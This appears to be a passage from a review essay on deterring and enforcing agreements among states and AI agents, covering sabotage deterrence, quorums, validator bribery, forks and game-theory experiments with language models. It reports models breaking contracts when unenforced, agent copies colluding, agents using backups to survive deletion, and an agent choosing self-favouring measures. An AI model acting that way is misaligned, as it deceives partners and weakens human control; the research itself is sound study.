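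In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on whether states could see what their rivals are doing. He imagines China buying chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. A state that counts chips and data centres may also miss a rival's better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If progress is fast, a state that is unsure about its rival may attack because it expects the rival, equally unsure, to attack first.

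Sabotage may also do too little damage. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that developers can restart a sabotaged training run from the last good saved version. In exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but he has yet to see this halt AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress without permanently stopping it. It adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

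Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM relies on preemption, so the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the target doesn't need to know who attacked it. They say one trigger for sabotage should be fully automated AI research, which most projections say would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that vague limits can still deter, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke an American nuclear response. In their view, the danger of war comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

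The point about preemption deals with the attribution problem, but it makes deterrence depend entirely on how well sabotage works. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival wreck it. In the example, a state whose bid failed would then still have an agreement worth 100, so any chance of winning 300 would justify trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would escalate and that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. Escalation restores the penalty for a failed bid only if the racing state believes its rivals would risk a wider war.

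Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which rivals can monitor more easily. Others would reduce the need for threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. In the example, resilience would reduce the prize for a first strike. If the prize fell from 300 to 150, a strike would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 80 per cent.

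### Deterring an agent that has backups

The same calculation applies to AI agents that could attack each other's servers, accounts or data, but an agent can have backups. If only the striker has them, it may lose nothing but the agreement when a strike fails. The threshold then falls from 50 to 33 per cent, which weakens deterrence. If the victim has them too, it can recover from a successful strike, so the striker wins less. With a prize of 150, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and deterrence is stronger than if neither side had backups.

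Backups also help retaliation survive. An agent can leave the order to retaliate on many machines, so an attacker has to disable all of them to prevent it. However, a copy saved before the attack has no record of who attacked, and one saved before the agreement has no record of the agreement. The agent needs to keep those records somewhere the attacker can't reach.

A threat to delete an agent has little force if the agent can be restored, so a rival would do better to threaten things that copying doesn't replace, such as money, computing power and permission to operate. These often belong to the agent's owner, so the threat may deter the owner rather than the agent. An agent with no owner to protect and no use for money would be hard to deter.

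A hostage helps secure an agreement only if the other party believes the giver would mind losing it. Rulers used to secure treaties by sending family members to each other's courts, but Schelling observes that a king who sends his daughter may be unable to prove he doesn't dislike her. A copy of an AI agent is even weaker security, because the agent may not care about losing one copy among many. A money deposit is more convincing if the other party can see what the agent or its owner would otherwise do with the money.

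Agents can also grow stronger much faster than states. One that rents a thousand extra machines might pass the threshold within minutes, before its partner can renegotiate or protect itself. Automatic retaliation would save time but make false alarms more dangerous. Schelling describes two armed watchmen who patrol the same building and would both be safer if they could agree to be slower to shoot. Two agents could similarly agree to wait an hour before retaliating, if their means of retaliation would survive that long.

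### Racing to commit

Agents that can make binding threats can also lock themselves into incompatible demands. Suppose two agents have 20 a round to divide, and A irrevocably commits itself to refusing anything less than 15. B's best response is to accept 5. But B could have made the same demand first. In Schelling's analysis, whoever commits first wins, but if both commit before either notices the other's commitment, both lose. Here the demands would add up to 30, so there would be no deal and each agent would get nothing.

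Software speeds up the race to commit first, since an agent can publish a binding program in an instant. Agents that read each other's code could include a clause that withdraws a demand if the other agent committed earlier. They would need a reliable record of who committed first, and the faster agent would still get the better deal. An agent might instead refuse to read messages, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't receive it. Schelling's twenty men can't talk the gunman into surrendering if he understands only a foreign language. But an agent that ignores messages will also miss the other agent's commitments, which makes a clash more likely.

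*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that all parties to any agreement on superintelligence publicly agree that whoever defects should suffer a penalty greater than the advantage gained. Manheim counts the future superintelligence as a participant, which would know from the agreement how to respond to a defection that led to its creation. In the example, a penalty of more than 200 would deter even a strike that was certain to win 300. But the defector would have built the system that is supposed to punish it and could try to train that system not to punish it, so the threat would deter only a defector that doubted it could succeed.

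## Distributed veto

Manheim's defector could disarm its punisher because it alone controlled the system. If several holders shared control of an enforcer, no single holder could misuse it or switch it off. Under a *k*-of-*n* quorum, an action goes ahead only if at least *k* of the *n* holders approve, so any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can veto it by refusing consent.

Suppose two agents put their deposits in a fund with seven holders, and every payment needs five signatures. A holder who wants to steal the fund needs four accomplices. But three holders who refuse to sign can stop the fund from compensating the victim of a breach. A different quorum would trade one danger for the other:

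| Signatures required (and holders needed for misuse) | Holders who can block a payment |
|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to eight, so each extra signature that protects against abuse makes inaction more likely.

A defector can also bribe holders not to sign. One who is about to lose a deposit of 1.5 could offer three holders almost 0.5 each. This works if a deadlock returns the deposits to their owners. If a deadlock freezes the deposits instead, the defector loses 1.5 either way and has no reason to bribe anyone. But then any three holders could refuse to release two honest agents' deposits until the agents paid them. Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity makes freezing the default, with software that halts a suspect task even if the human panel never responds.

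### Counting faulty members

Computer scientists developed quorums to cope with machines that fail. They call a group member Byzantine if it may do anything, including crash, lie, or tell different members different things. The validators of a blockchain face this problem when they must agree on a single order of transactions. The usual protocols work as long as fewer than a third of the validators are Byzantine, as Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026) explain in *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*. A group therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones.

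The bound comes from two requirements. The group can't demand more than *n* − *f* signatures, because the *f* faulty members may never answer and nobody can tell a crashed member from a slow one. It must also stop a cheat from spending the same coins twice by getting a different quorum to approve each payment. Any two quorums of *n* − *f* members share at least *n* − 2*f* members. That overlap must be greater than *f*, and so *n* must be greater than 3*f*, to guarantee that at least one shared member is honest and will refuse to sign both payments.

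Five of seven is such a quorum, with *f* = 2. Any two groups of five share at least three members, at most two of whom are faulty. With only six members, the group could require at most four signatures, and two groups of four might share only the two faulty members.

The proof assumes, without giving a reason, that only two members are faulty and that the other five follow the rules whatever anyone offers them. This amounts to denying premise 2 of the regress argument for most of the group. Avarikioti and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, *f* validators are Byzantine and all the others will take bribes or collude whenever that is profitable. An earlier paper, *CoBRA* (2025), showed that users in this setting can't be safe if they rely only on a certificate signed by a quorum, even when every message arrives within a known time.

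Avarikioti and colleagues' remedy is to have users do some checking. A user passes each certificate to "full nodes", which are computers that store records but have no vote, and waits for twice the maximum message delay. If a conflicting record turns up, the user accepts neither. As long as at least one full node is honest and always online, no two honest users will accept conflicting records, whatever the validators do. Users don't need to know which node is honest, and that node only has to keep copies and answer requests. The scheme has the usual drawback of a veto, because a user who has seen two conflicting certificates stays frozen permanently.

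Bribed validators can also leave out transactions, including a victim's complaint. If two of the five signers are corrupt, they earn two fifths of the fees and can spend them on bribes. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that this income lets them suppress transactions carrying less than two fifths of the fees on offer. To suppress more, the briber has to spend their own savings, so a victim can get a complaint through by attaching a high enough fee.

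### Bonds and the size of the prize

A bond is a deposit that a holder forfeits for misusing its power. Suppose five signers would each lose a bond of 20 by stealing the fund. A fund of 80 is safe because they would lose 100 in total, so no way of sharing it would leave all five better off. If the fund held 150, each could take 30, lose 20 and come out 10 ahead. *CoBRA* uses the same rule for validators, who cheat only for a bribe larger than the bond they would lose. The holders' bonds therefore have to grow with the fund. This is hard to arrange on a blockchain because, as Avarikioti and colleagues point out, the gain from spending coins twice has no natural limit.

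The bonds at risk can also total less than the bonds posted. When validators approve two conflicting payments, the certificates prove guilt only for those who signed both. With quorums of five out of seven, that may be three validators, who would lose 60 between them. If two of the three are saboteurs who don't care about money, the briber must compensate only one. Avarikioti and colleagues can therefore guarantee only that the attack costs more than a single validator's bond, less the reward for one block.

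Once validators leave and withdraw their bonds, they can sign a false history without losing money. A user who has been offline for longer than the bonds last may therefore return to find two histories and be unable to accept either.

Bonds can protect larger funds if signers are rewarded for betraying a theft. *STAKE* (2026) analyses a rule that divides the bonds of Byzantine members among those who betray them. Suppose the first signer to expose the theft keeps its own bond and receives the other four, worth 80. Each thief would then need a share of more than 100 to prefer stealing, so the five would not steal a fund below 500. However, the briber can pay the others to stay in the coalition, and according to *STAKE*, its power to do so grows with the Byzantine share of the group. The thieves could also make each other post a bond against betrayal.

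### Bribes with conditions

A signer who joins a theft too early risks its bond for nothing if the others back out. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) describes how a smart contract can remove that risk. The attacker publishes the contract on a second blockchain, and validators of the first commit to it. The contract signals them to attack only once those who have joined hold enough votes. Each validator gains by signing up, even though none would gain by cheating alone.

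Much of the reassuring theory leaves such contracts out. *CoBRA*, for instance, assumes that validators ignore a briber's promises because nothing outside the ledger makes those promises credible. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) designs three bribery contracts for Ethereum that make them credible. It calculates that an attacker could split the ledger with bribes of less than 0.09 ether, about $334, if validators cared only about profit. One of the contracts pays validators to leave, which increases the attacker's share of the remaining votes.

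A briber can corrupt a vote for almost nothing by attaching the right condition to the bribe. Suppose jurors who vote with the majority earn 10 and the rest earn nothing. The briber promises 11 to any juror who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. If the others vote truthfully, a juror now gets 11 by voting falsely and 10 by voting truthfully. If the others vote falsely, it gets 10 by voting falsely and nothing by voting truthfully. Every juror therefore votes for the false answer, which wins, and the briber owes nothing. Designers call this a p + epsilon attack, where p is the normal payment and epsilon is the small extra.

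The trick works because a juror's pay depends on how other jurors vote. The trick would not help the five signers if code took their bonds whenever they misused the fund, regardless of how anyone else acted. But code can do that only for breaches it can detect, such as two conflicting signatures. For anything that needs judgment, somebody has to vote on whether the holders misbehaved, and a briber can target those voters too.

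### Appeals that end in a split

Kleros, a court that runs on Ethereum, decides matters of judgment, such as whether a programmer delivered a decent website. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes how the court draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, with better odds for larger stakes. A juror who votes against the final ruling loses a deposit. The jurors who voted for it in the same round share the lost deposits and the fees.

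A party that loses can appeal to a jury with one more than twice as many members, so a jury of three grows to seven, then 15, then 31. Payments in every round depend on the outcome of the last appeal, which makes it risky to join a corrupt majority. Suppose each of seven jurors has a fee of 5 and a deposit of 20 at stake, six take bribes, and a later jury overturns their ruling. The seventh juror then receives 155, made up of all seven fees and the six lost deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. A p + epsilon briber would need to extend its promise to each larger jury. Kleros also instructs appeal jurors to look for evidence of such attacks.

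Larger juries cost more, and the wronged party may not be able to pay for one. Kleros lets outsiders fund an appeal in return for a chance to win the other side's stake, but they will do so only if they expect to win. Appeals also move from specialised courts to more general ones, where bribery is harder because more people have staked tokens, but jurors may know less about the subject. Under the highest court's policy, jurors who can't judge the case and see no sign of an attack should uphold the earlier ruling.

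None of this helps if an attacker holds most of the tokens. So once the jury in the highest court passes a set size, the next appeal is a forking vote, which can split Kleros and its token into parallel versions. Nobody rules on which version is the true one. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a discussion of the design, explains that tokens are valuable only where people bring disputes, because jurors earn their fees there. Users will probably avoid a version that produces unjust rulings, but they may also avoid an honest version that has kept only a few per cent of the community.

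Augur, a platform for betting on events, carried out a fork in 2026. *Augur* (2015) describes how token holders report what happened and can dispute a report by posting larger and larger bonds. Once the bonds reach 2.5 per cent of all tokens, the platform splits into "universes", and holders must move their tokens to the one they consider truthful. According to Augur's *Forking Explained*, they have at most 60 days, after which unmoved tokens are frozen. Those who had staked tokens on the true result receive 50 per cent more in that result's universe. Tokens in a false universe should become worthless, since few people would bet where false results win.

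The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question* reports that the dispute concerned NASA's Artemis II moon mission and that supporters had crowdfunded the fork as a test. The fork therefore showed that the forking process works, but not how holders would respond to a rich attacker. CoinGecko's *AUGUR REPV2_YES_1 Price* values all the tokens in the "Yes" universe at about $5 million and one day's trading at $242. Token holders with so little to lose can't safely settle a bet worth $50 million. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* describes a proposed redesign that would issue and auction new tokens after a fork, so that a manipulator would have to buy control twice.

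### The DAO theft

The best-known split followed a theft in June 2016, when someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The contract's code permitted every transfer, so the transfers were valid under the ledger's rules. Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and most users adopted the software in July. Others thought nobody should rewrite the ledger and kept the old software. Their version of the ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who owned ether before the split owned it in both versions afterwards.

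The operators of the computers that maintained the ledger could each choose which version to run, but they earned their rewards in that version's coins, which were worth only what other people would pay for them. The decision therefore rested with the investors, traders and businesses that used Ethereum. This contradicts premise 1 of the regress argument, because the parties themselves are the last layer of enforcement. Nobody has to force them to leave a ledger they believe is corrupt. They can also punish a failed enforcer without giving up cooperation, unlike the producers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, because they can keep trading in the other version.

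Users can still make a bad choice together. Each wants to be where the others are, so a trader may stay in a version it considers unjust, and a large exchange has far more influence than a single customer. A fork also copies only what is on the ledger. If a token represents a dollar in a bank, there is still only one dollar after the split, and the company that holds it decides which version's token to redeem. If AI agents traded in such tokens, or in computing time on rented servers, the company holding the dollars or servers would be the final enforcer of their agreements.

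### Whether divided power dissolves

Hobbes thought that dividing sovereign power dissolves it, because divided powers "mutually destroy each other". Ethereum did split in two, as he would have predicted. But unlike the sides in the English Civil War, which could not both control England, the two communities didn't need to fight, because each had a complete copy of the ledger and could use it without the other's consent.

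*Cryptoeconomic oracles* recommends forks for this reason. If an attacker with most of the votes forces through a wrong answer, dissenters can leave for a copy of the system, and with more honest members, that copy can outcompete the original. A majority that expects this has less to gain from a corrupt ruling, even if nobody leaves.

Hobbes's objection still applies when the holders control something that nobody can copy. If four of the seven holders want to pay the victim from the fund and three don't, the two sides can't each take a copy of the money. They need a rule for deadlocks, and someone outside the group to apply it if the rule is unclear.

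### Seven copies of one model

Suppose each of the seven holders has a 10 per cent chance of approving a fraudulent payment. If they err independently, the chance that at least five approve it is about 1 in 5,700. If they are copies of one AI model that always give the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. For real copies it is somewhere in between, because a language model's output is partly random.

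Copies are also easier to corrupt. A briber with access to the same model can test offers in private until one works, then send it to all seven. The copies may not need to communicate to collude, since each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

Under the Byzantine bound, seven holders can tolerate two faulty ones, so no single model should run more than two of them, which requires at least four different models. The same limit applies to anything else the holders share, such as an owner, a hosting company or the software that stores their signing keys. If one company hosted five holders, a thief could steal their keys from it instead of bribing them.

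AgentCity divides power between agents, software and people, so a flaw in one model doesn't directly affect all three. But if all seven adjudicators on its human panel asked the same model to summarise a case, one error in the summary could lead five of them to vote the same way.

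## Experiments in which AI agents enforce

Game theory predicts how fines, bribes and lost business would affect an enforcer that pursues its own payoff. Language models may behave differently, because they can misread a game, ignore its payoffs or cooperate by default. Since 2025, several research groups have had models play games in which someone can punish a breach, and have varied who has that power.

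### A judge with nothing to gain

Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench, a board game for two agents whose enforcer has no interests of its own. Each agent crosses a small grid and pays a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so they often need each other's chips. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one that doesn't scores nothing. Agents can promise to pay for some of each other's future moves but later refuse to do so.

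In some games, the agents first negotiated a contract. One kind listed particular squares, and code transferred the chip when the partner moved onto one. Another transferred points when an agent reached the goal. A third stayed in ordinary language, and an AI judge reread the negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covered it. Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards:

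| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both agents reached the goal | Promises outside the contract that agents broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Squares, applied by code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Points, applied by code | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Ordinary language, applied by an AI judge | 75% | 57% | 33% |

Enforcement barely changed how often agents kept their unenforced promises. The contracts about squares helped because agents needed fewer unenforced promises, and made 38 per cent fewer. Nearly all the gain came from the three models that had done worst without a contract. The weakest, Qwen-3-30B, had broken 94 per cent of its promises, and its joint score rose from 52 to 82 per cent of the maximum.

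The AI judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, but agents with an ordinary-language contract relied on it too much. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, a typical contract covered only 1.3 squares per agent. Agents with coded contracts proposed 3.0 extra exchanges per game to fill the gap, while those with ordinary-language contracts proposed 1.4.

Neither the code nor the judge could take a bribe, and the agents never met again. Newer models have since surpassed all six, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

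Later models still break contracts when nothing enforces them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customer or supplier under an eleven-week supply contract. The partner was a program that kept to the contract until it detected a breach. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol was the least reliable customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived, when the supplier could no longer respond by stopping deliveries.

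Sajja and colleagues then either told the models not to defect first or told them they would deal with the same partner again. Breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent of games, but the models often earned less. Developers have since replaced these models too, though the models are much closer to current ones than those in CT-Bench are.

### Peers who may punish

Without a judge, agents have to punish each other at their own expense. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game to test whether they would. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into the group's common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent before the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to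 reduce another member's tokens by 3 or increase them by 1.

If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains about 15.4, because contributing them would return only 4.6. The other six could wipe out that gain by spending one token each on punishment. The researchers compared the models with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 experiment:

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
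|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did, with almost no punishment. None of them contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so there was little to punish, and the result doesn't show whether they would have paid to stop a persistent cheat. The o1-mini agents did free-ride and mostly stayed in the group without sanctions. A voluntary enforcer can't control agents that are able to avoid it, unless they lose something by leaving.

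Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason before answering were worse at cooperating. They ran the games in early 2025 and tested two of the reasoning models only once each. All the models in the study are now old, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

Punishment can also fail because the players don't respond to it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated a human experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Four players contributed to a pool for ten rounds. In one version, they could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Among people, this option raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. Among the models, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

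The models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. The models also didn't seem to look ahead. In a separate test, even the largest usually contributed as much as before when told that a round was the last. The threats in repeated games work only on players that consider later rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol's withheld payments suggest that newer models do consider them. Teo also warns that the software recorded any reply it couldn't read as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

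### Punishing those who don't punish

In neither of these games could players identify those who had failed to punish and make them pay for it. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, added this second-order punishment to a simulation with eight agents built on Llama 3 70B. The agents ate in groups of four that split the bill, and each could order a cheap meal or an expensive one. The prompts assigned each agent one of four strategies:

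- Easy-going cooperators ordered cheaply and never punished.
- Punishers ordered cheaply and punished anyone who didn't.
- Reluctant cooperators ordered expensively until someone punished them.
- Moralists punished expensive orders, failures to punish them, and failures to punish those failures.

After each meal, every agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent, and might copy that agent's strategy. The chance of copying was 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the other agent's payoff minus its own. This was 50 per cent if the payoffs were equal and 73 per cent if the other agent's was 1 higher.

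The researchers tested two starting mixes of strategies under three settings. When they left it to the model how much punishment reduced payoffs, reluctant cooperators took over in both mixes. When each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the offender's by 3 or 6, reluctant cooperators died out in all four runs. Moralists took over completely in two of these runs. In the other two, they coexisted with ordinary punishers, whose payoffs were as high as theirs once nobody was left to punish.

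The moralists' prompts contained instructions to punish, and a formula determined which strategies spread. The simulation therefore shows that a language model can apply the rule correctly, but not that it would choose to punish when doing so leaves it worse off. Each setting was run only once, for ten meals, so chance may also explain which strategy won.

### A manager with a stake in the group

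In the Hierarchical Game, only one player, the manager, can punish. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play this public goods game for 20 rounds. Each token in the pool returned 0.32 to every agent. The manager saw what each worker contributed, while the workers saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards, and each token spent changed the worker's payoff by 3.

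A worker that keeps its 20 tokens gains 13.6, so the manager can deter this by threatening to spend 5 tokens on punishment. The manager also has a reason to carry out the threat, because its own share of the pool rises by 6.4 tokens a round if the worker goes back to contributing everything. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer also benefits from the work it polices.

The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and newer models have since overtaken them all. Seyedin and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating in any round where it contributed anything. By this measure, cooperation among copies of Grok 3 rose from 16 per cent without a manager to 100 per cent with one.

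Most of that rise may have had nothing to do with the manager, because the agents could talk to each other only in the games with a manager. In another experiment, Grok agents that could talk but had no manager cooperated 95 per cent of the time.

Groups that mixed five of the six models give a fairer comparison, because their members could always talk. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99 to 100 per cent in every mix. Without one, it was 99.5 per cent in the mix that left out Qwen, but between 80.5 and 90 per cent in the five that included it. Qwen had contributed nothing when it played silently with copies of itself. The manager therefore seems to have mattered most in groups with a free-rider, though the researchers ran each mix without a manager only twice. Even so, a group of one Qwen and four Claude agents cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time without a manager.

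In one experiment, a manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. The researchers recorded no punishments or rewards, but Qwen workers still cooperated 91 to 95 per cent of the time. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the workers may have followed what the manager said and did. Because no punishments were recorded, these games can't show whether the managers would have punished workers at a loss to themselves.

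### Paid managers and their voters

Seyedin and colleagues also tested what happened when an elected manager earned a salary of 5 tokens a round. Private offers of deals, such as rewards in return for votes, became more common in five of the six models:

| Model | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, unpaid manager | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
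| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Some of these offers were probably harmless. The software that sorted the messages counted proposals such as "I'll contribute 10 tokens if you do the same" as deals, and nobody had checked its categories against human judgment. Claude, which offered the most deals when the job was unpaid, also managed the groups that earned the most.

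The corrupt deals were also unreliable, as honest ones are when nothing enforces them. The parties kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. The voter broke 39 per cent and the manager 33 per cent.

Hurwicz hoped that voters could keep supervisors in check by removing those who let corruption continue. The agents elected a manager every five rounds, after hearing the current manager's defence and the other candidates' speeches. Groups with a single model never replaced a manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections (8.3 per cent), with Claude and Grok replacing each other all four times.

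The managers won without everyone's support because opposition votes were split among several challengers and whoever had the most votes won. With five voters, a manager that votes for itself needs only one other vote if the remaining three go to different candidates. To defeat the manager, the challengers' supporters had to agree on one candidate, as the players in Myerson's circle do, but the manager may have been the only obvious choice.

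However, low turnover is weak evidence against Hurwicz. Most of these groups cooperated almost fully, so the voters had little reason to want a new manager. His argument concerns voters who know they are suffering under a corrupt official. To test it, researchers would need to install a manager that neglects its job or abuses its power and see whether the agents vote it out.

### Punishing, recording and refusing

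*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishing, preventing and merely recording crimes in a simulated town. The town's ten agents could work, talk, vote and pass laws, but also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. All ten ran on a version of Grok 4.20, because an earlier Grok model had produced the most violent town in a similar simulation by another company. Newer Grok models have since appeared.

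Recording alone made no meaningful difference. When the system signed every action but nobody used the record, the town averaged 8.7 crimes per run, compared with 12.3 without a record. Each setup was run only three times, and the number of crimes varied widely between runs.

The researchers then let victims and witnesses report crimes. In one version, a report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over that kind of crime. In another, the signed record proved every accurate report. A third version refused crimes before they took effect. The table gives total crimes over five runs:

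| Rule | Reports only at the police station, three-day runs | Reports from anywhere, two-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | not tested |
| Punishment, with ordinary proof | 267 | 154 |
| Punishment, with proof from the record | 260 | 118 |
| Refusal | 0 | not tested |

Refusal worked by design because it blocked punches before they landed. Punishment had little effect when agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, because few did. When they could report from anywhere, the signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary proof.

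One agent, called Anchor, committed 86 per cent of the crimes in the two-day runs and received 54 of the 57 punishments. A punished agent typically committed its next crime one hour of game time later. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that Anchor's prompt told it to stir up conflict, and that it treated being reported as more conflict. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes under ordinary proof and 11 with the record. They may have been responding to the record itself or to their prompts, which promised that proof would be certain.

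Punishment may also have been too light to deter an agent that weighed the expected penalty against the gain. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. It would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than 38 per cent of crimes. But reporting was risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

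### When the host cheats

In those experiments, an honest program ran the town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues next divided the agents among three organisations. One of these, which included Anchor, hosted the platform and judged all reports. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then scripted the host to allow its own agents' crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes, and the host rejected all 42 genuine complaints and upheld all 55 false ones.

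The same cheating failed when each organisation kept its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it, so the two honest organisations blocked every crime and every false report.

The researchers acknowledge that these outcomes followed from the design. The agents' reactions were less predictable. Agents from the honest organisations filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although the host had upheld none. They didn't retaliate, and nobody proposed removing the host's agents from the town, though the rules allowed it. These reactions come closer to testing Hurwicz's argument, but the agents may have believed their prompts over their experience, since the prompts still stated that crimes were impossible and that the record would prove any report.

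The design also gives each organisation a veto over the others, so a dishonest organisation could have blocked every action by its rivals' agents, but the script never included such an attempt. Two of the three authors designed the protocol that performed best, and all three designed the rules that run on it. They registered their predictions in advance and published the data from all 79 main runs.

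### Tests still missing

No published experiment seems to have tested a setup in which one AI enforcer oversees another and both can be bribed. Seyedin and colleagues note that their game lacks hierarchies with several levels, reputation and the option to leave. Only the manager in that game could transfer tokens, so workers who wanted it to overlook a breach could offer only votes and promises. In the simulated town, the dishonest host followed a script, so its conduct is not evidence of when a model would choose to cheat.

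Hyland-Wood and colleagues mention two experiments that come closer to having AI agents enforce agreements. In a market with 18 agents, using a mediator to guarantee both sides of each trade worked better than costly punishment or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents in conflict set up a tournament to settle which should give way. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself.

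It is also unknown whether agents would stop cooperating to punish a failed enforcer, which is the threat that keeps Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer honest. Researchers could test this by extending the Hierarchical Game so that workers can pay the manager to ignore a breach, and an inspector who also accepts payments can fine the manager. The manager's income would depend on the workers' contributions in some games and be fixed in others. If the theory applies to language models, managers on a fixed income should be easier to bribe. Another version could put the bribes in a smart contract to test how much honesty depends on corrupt deals being hard to enforce.
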